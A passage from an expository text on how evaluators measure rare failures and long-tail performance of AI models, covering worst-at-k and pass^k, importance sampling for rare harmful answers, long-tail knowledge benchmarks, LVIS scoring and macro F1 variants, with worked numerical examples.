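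Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, doubt that one tail fraction suits every use. They argue that a small fraction suits medical or legal advice but can make a model needlessly cautious in creative writing. They train a single model that takes the tail fraction as an input, so users can set it themselves. This works when the user bears the harm, but people whom an answer defames or stereotypes have no say in the setting.

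The people exposed to the harm, or a body accountable to them, have the best claim to set the evaluation weights, and they should do so before seeing the scores. Reporting several tail fractions makes the conclusions depend less on the choice of fraction. In *SHARP*, using the worst 10% or 2.5% of prompts instead of the worst 5% swaps only one pair of models in the ranking.

### The order of averaging

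A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a loss depends on both the prompt and the answer. Löhr and colleagues distinguish three ways to take the tail of a loss with two sources of randomness. A hypothetical test has ten equally common prompts with ten equally likely answers each, and the tail is the worst 10%. Model E has a loss of 5 on every answer to one prompt and a loss of 10 on one of the ten answers to each of four other prompts. Model F has a loss of 6 on one of the ten answers to every prompt. All other losses are zero.

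| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Tail over all 100 prompt-answer pairs | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Tail over the answers to each prompt, then the mean over prompts | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Mean over the answers to each prompt, then the tail over prompts | 5.0 | 0.6 |

For model E, the worst ten pairs have four losses of 10 and six of 5, which average 7.0. Taking the tail within each prompt gives a loss of 5 for one prompt, 10 for four and 0 for five, which average 4.5. If we average within each prompt first, the worst 10% is a single prompt with an average loss of 5. Model F looks safer than model E on the first and third measures and more dangerous on the second.

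The tail average over all prompt-answer pairs is always at least as large as the other two. CVaR is the worst-case average over a set of reweightings, as shown in the warfarin section, and the other two averages allow only some of those reweightings. One of them shifts weight only between answers to the same prompt, and the other only between whole prompts.

Löhr and colleagues prefer the tail over all pairs in safety-critical uses. Averaging each patient's tail can hide severe errors on a few patients behind good results for the rest. Liu and colleagues nevertheless train on such an average, with prompts in place of patients. Taking each prompt's mean first and then the tail of those means, as in the worst-case subpopulation measure for warfarin, finds prompts that a model regularly handles badly but can miss rare, severe answers.

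Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, argue that current safety evaluations search for prompts that produce harm but neglect the randomness in a model's answers to any one prompt. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million answer would appear about a thousand times daily. They estimate such probabilities for a single prompt by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which give harmful answers more often, and correcting for the difference between those versions and the original.

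*SHARP* uses one answer per prompt, so a prompt in its worst 5% may be one that the model always handles badly or one on which it gave an unusually bad answer. Telling these cases apart requires several answers to the same prompt.

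## HealthBench: the worst of several answers

An evaluator who has several answers from a model to the same question can score the model on the worst one. OpenAI included this measure in HealthBench, a test of health advice that it released in May 2025.

### From rubric points to worst-at-k

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey. The test has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the responses. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses only the mental health conversations. Suppose the criteria for one question are worth 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about medicines, and −6 for recommending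 a harmful home remedy. A response that tells the person to call an ambulance but also recommends the remedy scores (10 − 6)/15, or 27%. A model's overall score is the mean over conversations.

The leading models barely differ on that mean. On the 610 mental health conversations, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 61.0% and 62.7%, each with a 95% interval of about ±2 points.

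Worst-at-k starts from $n$ answers to the same question. With their scores in order from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, the expected lowest score among $k$ answers picked at random is

$$W_k = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \binom{n-i}{k-1}\, s_{(i)}.$$

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the six possible pairs, three have 0.2 as their lowest score, two have 0.6 and one has 0.7, so $W_2$ = (0.6 + 1.2 + 0.7)/6 = 0.42. The mean, $W_1$, is 0.60, while $W_3$ is 0.30 and $W_4$ is 0.20. The evaluator then averages $W_k$ over all questions. A larger $k$ puts more weight on the lowest scores, as a smaller $\alpha$ does in CVaR.

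For a single question, worst-at-k is a spectral risk measure, because worse answers never get less weight than better ones. The results are then averaged equally across questions. Worst-at-k therefore reflects how much a model's answers to the same question vary, but unlike the CVaR over prompts, it does not pick out the questions on which the model does worst.

### Published curves

The survey reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third, although the best models had doubled their average scores within a year.

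*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to six models on 60 clinical cases, with ten answers per case, each scored from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for $k$ up to 3 and about 0.4 at $k$ = 10, and OpenAI's o3 levelled off at about 0.4 from $k$ = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds of their scores by $k$ = 10, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1 at $k$ = 10. MedGPT, a medical model, scored highest throughout and lost about a third of its score. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, the Chinese company that makes MedGPT. All six models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

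Wang and colleagues treat a low worst-at-k score as a sign of instability, but a consistently poor model also scores low. On the full set of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 0 and 0.37 on all 30 criteria, so its answers had little room to get worse. The drop from $W_1$ to $W_k$ is a better sign of inconsistency than $W_k$ itself.

Grading errors also lower the score, and the effect grows with $k$. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a perfect model gets a worst-at-10 score of only 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the grader, although it was one of the models under test. On 411 oncology criteria, its agreement with physicians was 0.601, where 1 is perfect, and the physicians' average agreement with one another was 0.625. With that much disagreement, part of the decline in the curves probably comes from the grading.

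Ranking models by their worst run instead of their mean can change their order on graded scores. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) ran each model three times on 100 data analysis tasks and combined the results into an error score. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest mean error, 0.211, followed by GLM 5.3 with 0.268. But GPT-6 Astra's worst run scored 0.302, and GLM 5.3's worst run scored 0.279. Three runs are weak evidence for a gap of 0.023. The worst whole run is also a milder measure than worst-at-k, which takes the worst answer to each question before averaging. When whole runs are compared, bad answers to different tasks in different runs partly average out.

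### The same average with two patterns of failure

Suppose two models are both right 90% of the time. Model G always fails on the same tenth of the questions and is always right on the rest. Model H has a 10% chance of failing each time it answers any question.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one try | 90% | 90% |
| Questions never failed in 8 tries | 90% | 43% |
| Questions answered correctly at least once in 8 tries | 90% | almost 100% |
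| Correct by majority vote over 3 tries | 90% | 97% |

The 43% is 0.9⁸. Someone who asks a single question once runs the same risk with either model. The same is true of someone who asks eight different questions, since the chance that all eight answers are right is about 43% with both. The models differ only when the same question comes up repeatedly, because one person asks again, many people ask it or a company runs the same job every day.

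Model G always gets the same tenth of questions wrong, so a patient who asks one of them again to be sure will be reassured by a matching wrong answer. But the developer can find these failures by trying each question once, and can then pass those questions to a person.

Asking model H the same question again helps a patient who notices when the two answers disagree. Testing helps the developer much less, because the 43% of questions that model H got right in all eight tries are no safer than the others. It will fail on a tenth of future tries at those questions too.

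In *Grouping the Stochastic Machine*, Andrikopoulos (2026) argues from this distinction that a written instruction can correct a failure with one consistent cause, but scattered failures call for a different model or less random sampling. In his test of six programming tasks with five tries each, Claude Opus 4.8 failed one task all five times for the same reason, then passed all five times after he added one rule to its instructions. A later model passed the same task once in five tries without the rule. That result looked like scatter, but the four failures again had a single cause, and the rule fixed them. He concludes that the pass rate is only a first screen and that someone has to read the failures. His test is far too small to show how often this works.

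### Succeeding in all k tries

Testers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, usually record only success or failure. With scores of 0 and 1, the worst of $k$ tries is 1 only if all of them succeed. Worst-at-k is then the same as pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for agents that handle customer service requests. It defines pass^k as the chance that all $k$ independent tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ tries at a task, the unbiased estimate of its pass^k on that task is

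$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For 6 successes in 8 tries and $k$ = 2, this gives 15/28, or 54%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that in the original test, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries at retail tasks but succeeded on all eight tries ($k$ = 8) only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

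Current models still show large drops. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models complete 45 auditing documents, eight times each. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the variation in outcomes that arises between tries at the same task, $(\text{pass}^1 - \text{pass}^2)/\big(\text{pass}^1(1-\text{pass}^1)\big)$. This share would be 0% for model G and 100% for model H.

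| Model | One try | All 8 tries | At least 1 of 8 | Variation between tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 76% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 44% | 28% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 8 of the 45 documents right every time and 25 wrong every time. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 26 documents but got none right every time. An auditing firm could test which kinds of document Gemini 3.8 Flash handles reliably and give it those, but it would have to check everything Kimi K3 did.

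The pass rate is also strict because a document fails if it misses any one of its roughly ten criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the criteria. If it met each of ten criteria independently at that rate, about 65% of its documents would pass, close to the observed 69%. The results also depend on how long a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra ran at its medium setting, where its single-try rate was 44%. At its maximum setting, the rate was 71%.

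Consistency also depends on the tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on one try, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. It kept four fifths of its score over 20 tries, compared with less than a third over eight tries on the auditing documents. Kimi K3 again solved most tasks at least once but few of them every time, with 93.9% on pass@20 and 17.6% on pass^20.

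These pass^20 values come from a "plug-in" estimate, which normally means raising the observed success rate to the 20th power. That estimate is too high on average. For a task with a true success rate of 95%, the real pass^20 is 36%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 tries averages 52%. The unbiased formula avoids this, but when $k = n$ it scores each task as either 0 or 1, so it needs many tasks to give a stable average.

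### Importance sampling for rare answers

Eight or 20 tries will almost never reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and even 500 would miss it 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most probable answer was harmful on 1.6% of the requests. But after 10,000 random answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%.

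Their remedy, sampling from a substitute model and then correcting for the difference, is called importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model under test gives answer $x$, let $q(x)$ be the probability under the substitute, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

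where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are answers from the substitute. The first step multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, which changes nothing as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever $p(x)$ is. The ratio $p/q$ is the weight of each answer. Evaluators can calculate it because a language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer.

Suppose the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, and the substitute gives harmful answers one time in five. If every harmful answer has the same ratio of true to substitute probability, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Out of 500 answers from the substitute, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. Its standard error is about 9% of its value. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

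Real ratios are uneven, and this is the method's main weakness. If half of the harmful probability belongs to one kind of answer that the substitute gives only once in 100,000 tries, a sample of 500 will almost always miss it. The estimate will then be half the true value, with nothing in the sample to reveal the error. When such an answer does turn up, its weight is 0.00005/0.00001 = 5, and it alone makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but any one of them can be far off. Angell and colleagues therefore choose the substitute closest to the ideal one, which would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the model.

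The researchers compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 answers. The two generally agreed, even though importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The counts are a limited check, because ten harmful answers out of 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The researchers also had to leave out requests with a count of zero, which gave them nothing to compare with. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check directly.

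The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot apply it to most commercial models. It depends on an automated judge as well. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, its mistakes will far outnumber the harmful answers when their true rate is one in a million.

### Forecasting from the tail

An accurate probability of a harmful answer to one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for other prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to provoke bad answers, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave at scale therefore has to consider the whole distribution of prompts.

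Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose risk is at most $\tau$. If users send $n$ independent prompts from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. If one prompt in 1,000 has a risk above $\tau$, this chance is 63% for 1,000 prompts.

A test set of ordinary size contains no prompts from the far tail, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. Extrapolation is justified by extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, because the tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. The evaluator fits one of these shapes to the highest observed values and extends it.

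Suppose that out of 10,000 test prompts, 1,000 have a risk above one in a million, 100 have a risk above one in 100,000, and 10 have a risk above one in 10,000. Each time the number of prompts falls tenfold, the risk rises tenfold. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 has a risk above 1%, and 100,000 new prompts will include at least one of these with a probability of 63%. At one prompt in ten million, the pattern would give a risk of 100%. Risk cannot go any higher, so the pattern must stop holding at some point, and the test data cannot show where.

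Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among prompts that a model has not yet received. Angell and colleagues explain that this required a risk estimate for every test prompt, and that sampling would have taken too much compute. Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of one fixed output, chosen by hand, as a stand-in. Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a harmful answer, whatever its wording.

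Angell and colleagues tested the combination on 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of these to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas a real forecast might have to cover millions of times as many prompts as were tested. The random split could also put rewordings of the same request in both sets, making them more alike than test prompts and real use would be.

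### Reaching a rare event in steps

RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimates how rare a behaviour is across prompts without access to the model's weights. It always takes the model's most probable next token, so each prompt has one answer and all the variation comes from the prompts. The behaviours are very long answers and repetitive answers, which are wasteful rather than dangerous.

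The method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before,

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

Suppose the evaluator wants the probability of an answer longer than 10,000 tokens. She draws 50 prompts, and the longest five answers exceed 900 tokens, so $P(F_1)$ is about 10%. Starting from those five prompts, she generates 50 varied prompts whose answers all exceed 900 tokens, and sets the next level at the length the longest five exceed. After three such steps, 15 of the 50 answers in the current set exceed 10,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003, from about 200 prompts. Drawing 200 prompts directly would most likely have produced no answer longer than 10,000 tokens.

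Each factor comes from a small sample, so the errors compound. The prompts in each new set also descend from only a few earlier ones, so if those few share a peculiarity, the method may explore only one of several ways that long answers arise.

RARETRAP uses a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts. Models that receive the same distribution of prompts can be compared fairly. But the prompts are not a sample of what people type, and the paper warns against reading the results as estimates of how often a behaviour will occur in use.

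## PopQA and LVIS: rare entities and rare classes

Models fail on rare subjects as well as rare answers. A rare subject might be a village, a minor film or a kitchen tool that few people have written about or photographed. Researchers call the many subjects like these the long tail. A model's score on a general knowledge test depends heavily on how many of the questions come from the tail.

### Page views as a measure of popularity

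Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions. They drew facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a question with a template such as "Who was the director of …?". They measured a question's popularity by its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a proxy for how often the web, and so the training data, mentions the subject.

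The researchers tested ten models without web access. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Model | All questions | 4,000 least popular | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 25% | 16% | about 29% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 35% | 19% | about 41% |

The larger model gained 12 points on the more popular questions and 3 points on the least popular ones, so the overall gain of 10 points overstates the improvement on the tail. Popularity did not matter for every type of fact. Models often named the right country for an obscure place, probably because they could guess it from the place's name.

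Mallen and colleagues then added retrieval, in which a program searched Wikipedia for the question and placed the best-matching paragraph before it. GPT-3 went from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%, which raised its accuracy by 7 points. The paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped and 14% of those where it hurt. Retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects, while GPT-3 did as well or better without it on popular ones. The researchers therefore retrieved text only for questions below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each type of fact. The best such system reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

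### Counting the training documents

Page views are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted training documents directly, using models whose training data are public. For each question, they searched 2.1 terabytes of text for documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They checked a sample of these documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

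BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of quiz questions correctly when its training data had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it had about 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. When a smaller model was retrained without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents and changed little on those that had lost few, which it mostly got wrong anyway.

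On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, millions of times as many as BLOOM, to match human accuracy. (The paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$.) The estimate assumes that models improve only by getting larger.

The choice of popularity measure affects which questions count as tail questions, and it matters most in the tail. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning the subject alone, or the answer alone, predicts accuracy over all questions but not over those where fewer than five documents mention both. Page views of the subject probably have the same weakness, since a famous person can have an obscure birthplace. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) averages the page views of subject and answer. Other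 test sets, according to *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024), count the links to the subject's Wikipedia page, or how often the subject appears together with the type of fact the question asks for.

### One set of answers, three scores

Popularity is a continuous quantity, like age in the warfarin data, so an evaluator who wants groups has to cut it into bins. PopQA and the document counts use bins on a logarithmic scale. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each bin the same total popularity. It sorts the entities of each kind from most to least popular. The entities that account for the first third of the total popularity score are the head, those that account for the next third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. When popularity is measured by votes on the film database IMDb, the head has 767 titles, the torso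 4,113 and the tail 7.5 million.

The benchmark has 18,171 questions, with equal numbers from the three bins. GPT-4 answered 40.3% correctly in the head, 33.4% in the torso and 19.0% in the tail. The published overall score of 30.9% is the mean of the three. On questions about films, the scores were 59.3%, 55.0% and 10.9%, and other weights would have given a very different result:

| Weighting of the film questions | Head | Torso | Tail | GPT-4's score |
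|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bin counts equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Each title counts equally | 0.01% | 0.05% | 99.94% | 10.9% |
| Users ask only about the best-known titles | 100% | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |

The 10.9% estimates how much GPT-4 knew about films in general. The 41.7% is closer to what users would see if they asked about each film in proportion to its votes, because each bin has a third of the votes. That figure is probably a little low, because users who ask about the tail would mostly pick its better-known titles, whereas the benchmark samples titles at random. Outsiders can't check the true mix of questions because, as Sun and colleagues note, the query logs of the major language models and search engines are not public. Two developers can therefore report very different scores for short factual questions without either having made a mistake. Publishing the score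 for each bin lets readers apply their own weights.

Such bins are relative to their subject area. GPT-4 scored only 15.8% on head questions about academic research, because even the best-known scholars and papers are obscure to most people. On questions about books, it scored slightly higher in the torso (24.3%) than in the head (22.8%).

The prompt also allowed the models to answer "unsure". GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 23.3% of head questions but only 15.9% of tail questions, because it declined to answer most tail questions. Llama 2, an open model, gave wrong answers to 30.3% of head questions and 38.6% of tail questions. If a missing answer does less harm than a false one, GPT-4's tail score of 19.0% understates how well it handled obscure subjects.

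Test format can also add errors. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a different novel called *Choke* and is better known than the correct author, Stuart Woods. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the same tendency in multiple-choice tests, where models picked famous wrong options over less famous right ones. Accuracy on the same questions changed a great deal when the researchers replaced the wrong options with more or less popular ones.

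### Current models from memory

The models in these three studies date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones store far more knowledge. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a February 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, concludes that model growth has mainly improved average performance, while failures on rare knowledge persist.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, attribute the problem to recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that show the original passage up to the fact. It counts as known if, without the passage, the model can answer all four questions about it, including two that ask about the fact in reverse. In each case, the model must be right in more than half of eight tries.

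GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning before answering, they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be encoded, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

Part of that contrast comes from the definitions. Suppose a model passes any single task with a probability of 95% for a popular fact and 85% for a rare one, independently of the other tasks. It then passes at least one of two tasks for 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, a gap of 2 points. It passes all four questions for 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. Real tasks about one fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but a strict pass mark still produces a wider gap than a lenient one. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, which is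 better evidence for the researchers' explanation.

Another way to measure knowledge is to let the model decide what to say. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models in September and October 2026 for everything they knew about each of 500 subjects. The subjects came from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and counted equally, so the test is closer to weighting by entity than by use. However, the researchers excluded short articles, which removed many of the most obscure subjects. Precision is the share of the model's statements that Wikipedia and a set of web pages support. Recall is the share of the facts in those sources that the model stated.

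| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% |

No model stated more than 35% of the facts. This recall is a lower bound on what the models know, because they may leave out facts they know. True precision may also be higher than measured precision, because the reference pages omit some true facts about a subject.

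### Current models with search

Many assistants can now search the web, which should help most with obscure subjects. The *SimpleQA Verified* paper (2025) reports near-perfect scores on its short factual questions when models have tools, and recommends the test only for measuring what models know without them.

Other results are less encouraging. In *WildSEEK* (2026), which tests models on information-seeking questions, search changed the factuality scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests models on questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search, 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, and 41.0% and 36.1% with two other search tools. Bad search results thus still mislead a strong model, as they misled GPT-3 on a tenth of PopQA's questions.

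When a model can use search, its score also depends on the search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore tests memory and search separately and gives all models the same search engine. The results above are also averages over all questions, so they don't show whether search has closed the gap for rare subjects. To find out, an evaluator has to report results for each popularity bin with and without search.

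### Rare object classes in LVIS

Image collections also have a long tail, with many chairs and few thimbles. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) built *LVIS* to test how well models find and outline objects of many classes in photographs. Its current version has 1,203 classes, grouped by the number of training images that contain them.

| Bin | Training images with the class | Number of classes | Share of the overall score |
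|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 to 10 | 337 | 28% |
| Common | 11 to 100 | 461 | 38% |
| Frequent | more than 100 | 405 | 34% |

LVIS scores each class by its average precision (AP). The model marks objects in the test images and gives each detection a class and a confidence. The evaluator sorts all detections of one class by confidence, counts as correct those that overlap a real object closely enough, and averages the precision over the levels of recall reached down the list. Suppose a class has two objects in the test images, and the model's three detections, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1/1 when the model finds the first object and 2/3 when it finds the second, so the AP is 0.83. LVIS repeats this for ten overlap thresholds and takes the mean.

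The overall score is a macro average over classes, so the thimble class counts as much as the chair class. LVIS also reports the mean AP of each bin.

Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* that the AP of thimbles could depend on a program's detections of other classes, although in principle it depends only on how the program ranks its thimble detections. The standard evaluation kept only the 300 most confident detections per image across all classes, and a program that chooses among 1,203 classes can easily produce more than that. Programs also tend to be less confident about classes they have seen only a few times, so weak guesses at chairs and people can push a correct thimble detection off the list.

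In the example above, if the cap removes the second correct detection, the AP of the class falls from 0.83 to 0.5 although the program found both objects. If the developer then multiplies the confidence of every thimble detection by ten, their order stays the same, so the AP should not change. But more of them fit under the cap, and the score rises. Losing some low-confidence chair detections barely lowers the chair AP, because they come at the bottom of a long list. Dave and colleagues found that a similar re-ranking, simple but with no sensible purpose, could raise the overall score by a large margin.

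Their remedy is to cap the number of detections per class over the whole test set instead of the number per image, so that detections of one class no longer displace those of another. When they re-evaluated recent methods this way, many of the reported gains disappeared. Those methods had partly changed which classes appeared in the per-image list of detections, without getting better at recognising rare objects.

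Competition between classes does matter in use, though. A robot that acts on every detection above a fixed confidence needs a confidence of 0.6 to mean the same thing for a thimble as for a chair. Dave and colleagues therefore proposed a second score, which ranks the detections of all classes in one list. Each object counts equally in this score, so frequent classes dominate it, and it can complement the per-class score but not replace it.

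The bins are harder to interpret for newer models that were not trained on LVIS. *DINO-X* (2024), from the research institute IDEA, reports an AP of 52.4 on all classes and 56.5 on the rare ones for one such model. For these models, "rare" describes how often a class appears in the LVIS training images, not in their own training data. A gap between the bins would show that a model does worse on certain classes, but not that it had few training examples of them.

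### Balanced accuracy and two kinds of macro F1

When a program gives each item exactly one class, evaluators often summarise the results with balanced accuracy or macro F1. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recalls of all classes, in other words the macro average over classes from the first section. It ignores false alarms, except that each one is also a miss for some other class. The F1 score of a class combines its precision $P_c$ and recall $R_c$ in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

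$$F_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}.$$

Researchers use two formulas for macro F1 over $m$ classes. One takes the mean of the F1 scores. The other first averages precision and recall over the classes, giving $\bar P$ and $\bar R$, and then combines the two averages:

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} F_c, \qquad F_{\text{avg}} = \frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}.$$

Suppose two programs, J and K, sort 100 photographs by species, of which 80 show a sheep, 10 a goat and 10 a llama. Each row shows how the programs labeled the photographs of one species.

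| True class | J: sheep | J: goat | J: llama | K: sheep | K: goat | K: llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep (80) | 60 | 20 | 0 | 72 | 4 | 4 |
| Goats (10) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llamas (10) | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

J labels 38 animals as goats, including all 10 actual goats, so goats have a precision of 26%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 42%. It labels only two animals as llamas, both correctly, and misses the other 8 llamas, so llamas have a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 33%. Sheep have an F1 of 86%. K has equal precision and recall in each class, at 90% for sheep and 50% for goats and llamas.

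| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| $F_{\text{mean}}$ | 53.6% | 63.3% |
| $F_{\text{avg}}$ | 69.8% | 63.3% |

K scores almost 10 points higher than J on one macro F1 and more than 6 points lower on the other. Averaging precision and recall across classes first lets the perfect precision for llamas make up for the poor precision for goats, and the perfect recall for goats make up for the poor recall for llamas. The mean of the F1 scores prevents this by combining precision and recall within each class before averaging. $F_{\text{avg}}$ is never lower than $F_{\text{mean}}$, and *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) showed that the difference can be as large as 0.5.

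$F_{\text{mean}}$ is the better choice for an evaluator who cares about each class, since a program cannot score well on it by trading one class's misses for another's false alarms. Researchers should state which formula they use, because the name "macro F1" does not specify it. Neither macro F1 nor balanced accuracy replaces the worst-class score. K's recall on its worst classes is 50% and J's is 20%, but none of the four summaries shows this gap.

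### Languages as a third long tail

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turns each feature in the *World Atlas of Language Structures* into a multiple-choice question, such as whether a language has one word for both "hand" and "arm" or two. The atlas records up to 192 features for each of 2,660 languages. The test measures what a model knows about a language, not how well the model uses it.

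| | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.6% | 12.9% |
| Always the most frequent answer | 53.9% | |
| Random guessing | 23.4% | |

Always giving the most frequent answer, regardless of the language, beats all three models, though none of them is among today's strongest. The researchers also report macro F1 because this rule scores poorly on it. If a feature has four possible values and the most frequent covers 54% of languages, the rule has an F1 of 70% on that value and 0 on the others. Its macro F1 ($F_{\text{mean}}$) is 17.5%, and its balanced accuracy is 25%, the same as random guessing.

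Languages also have a long tail. Arčon and colleagues grouped them into six classes by the amount of digital text and other resources available. The lowest class has 2,191 languages and the highest only 7, including Spanish. Accuracy rose with class for all three models, and the size of a language's Wikipedia was the best predictor of accuracy among the eight factors they compared.

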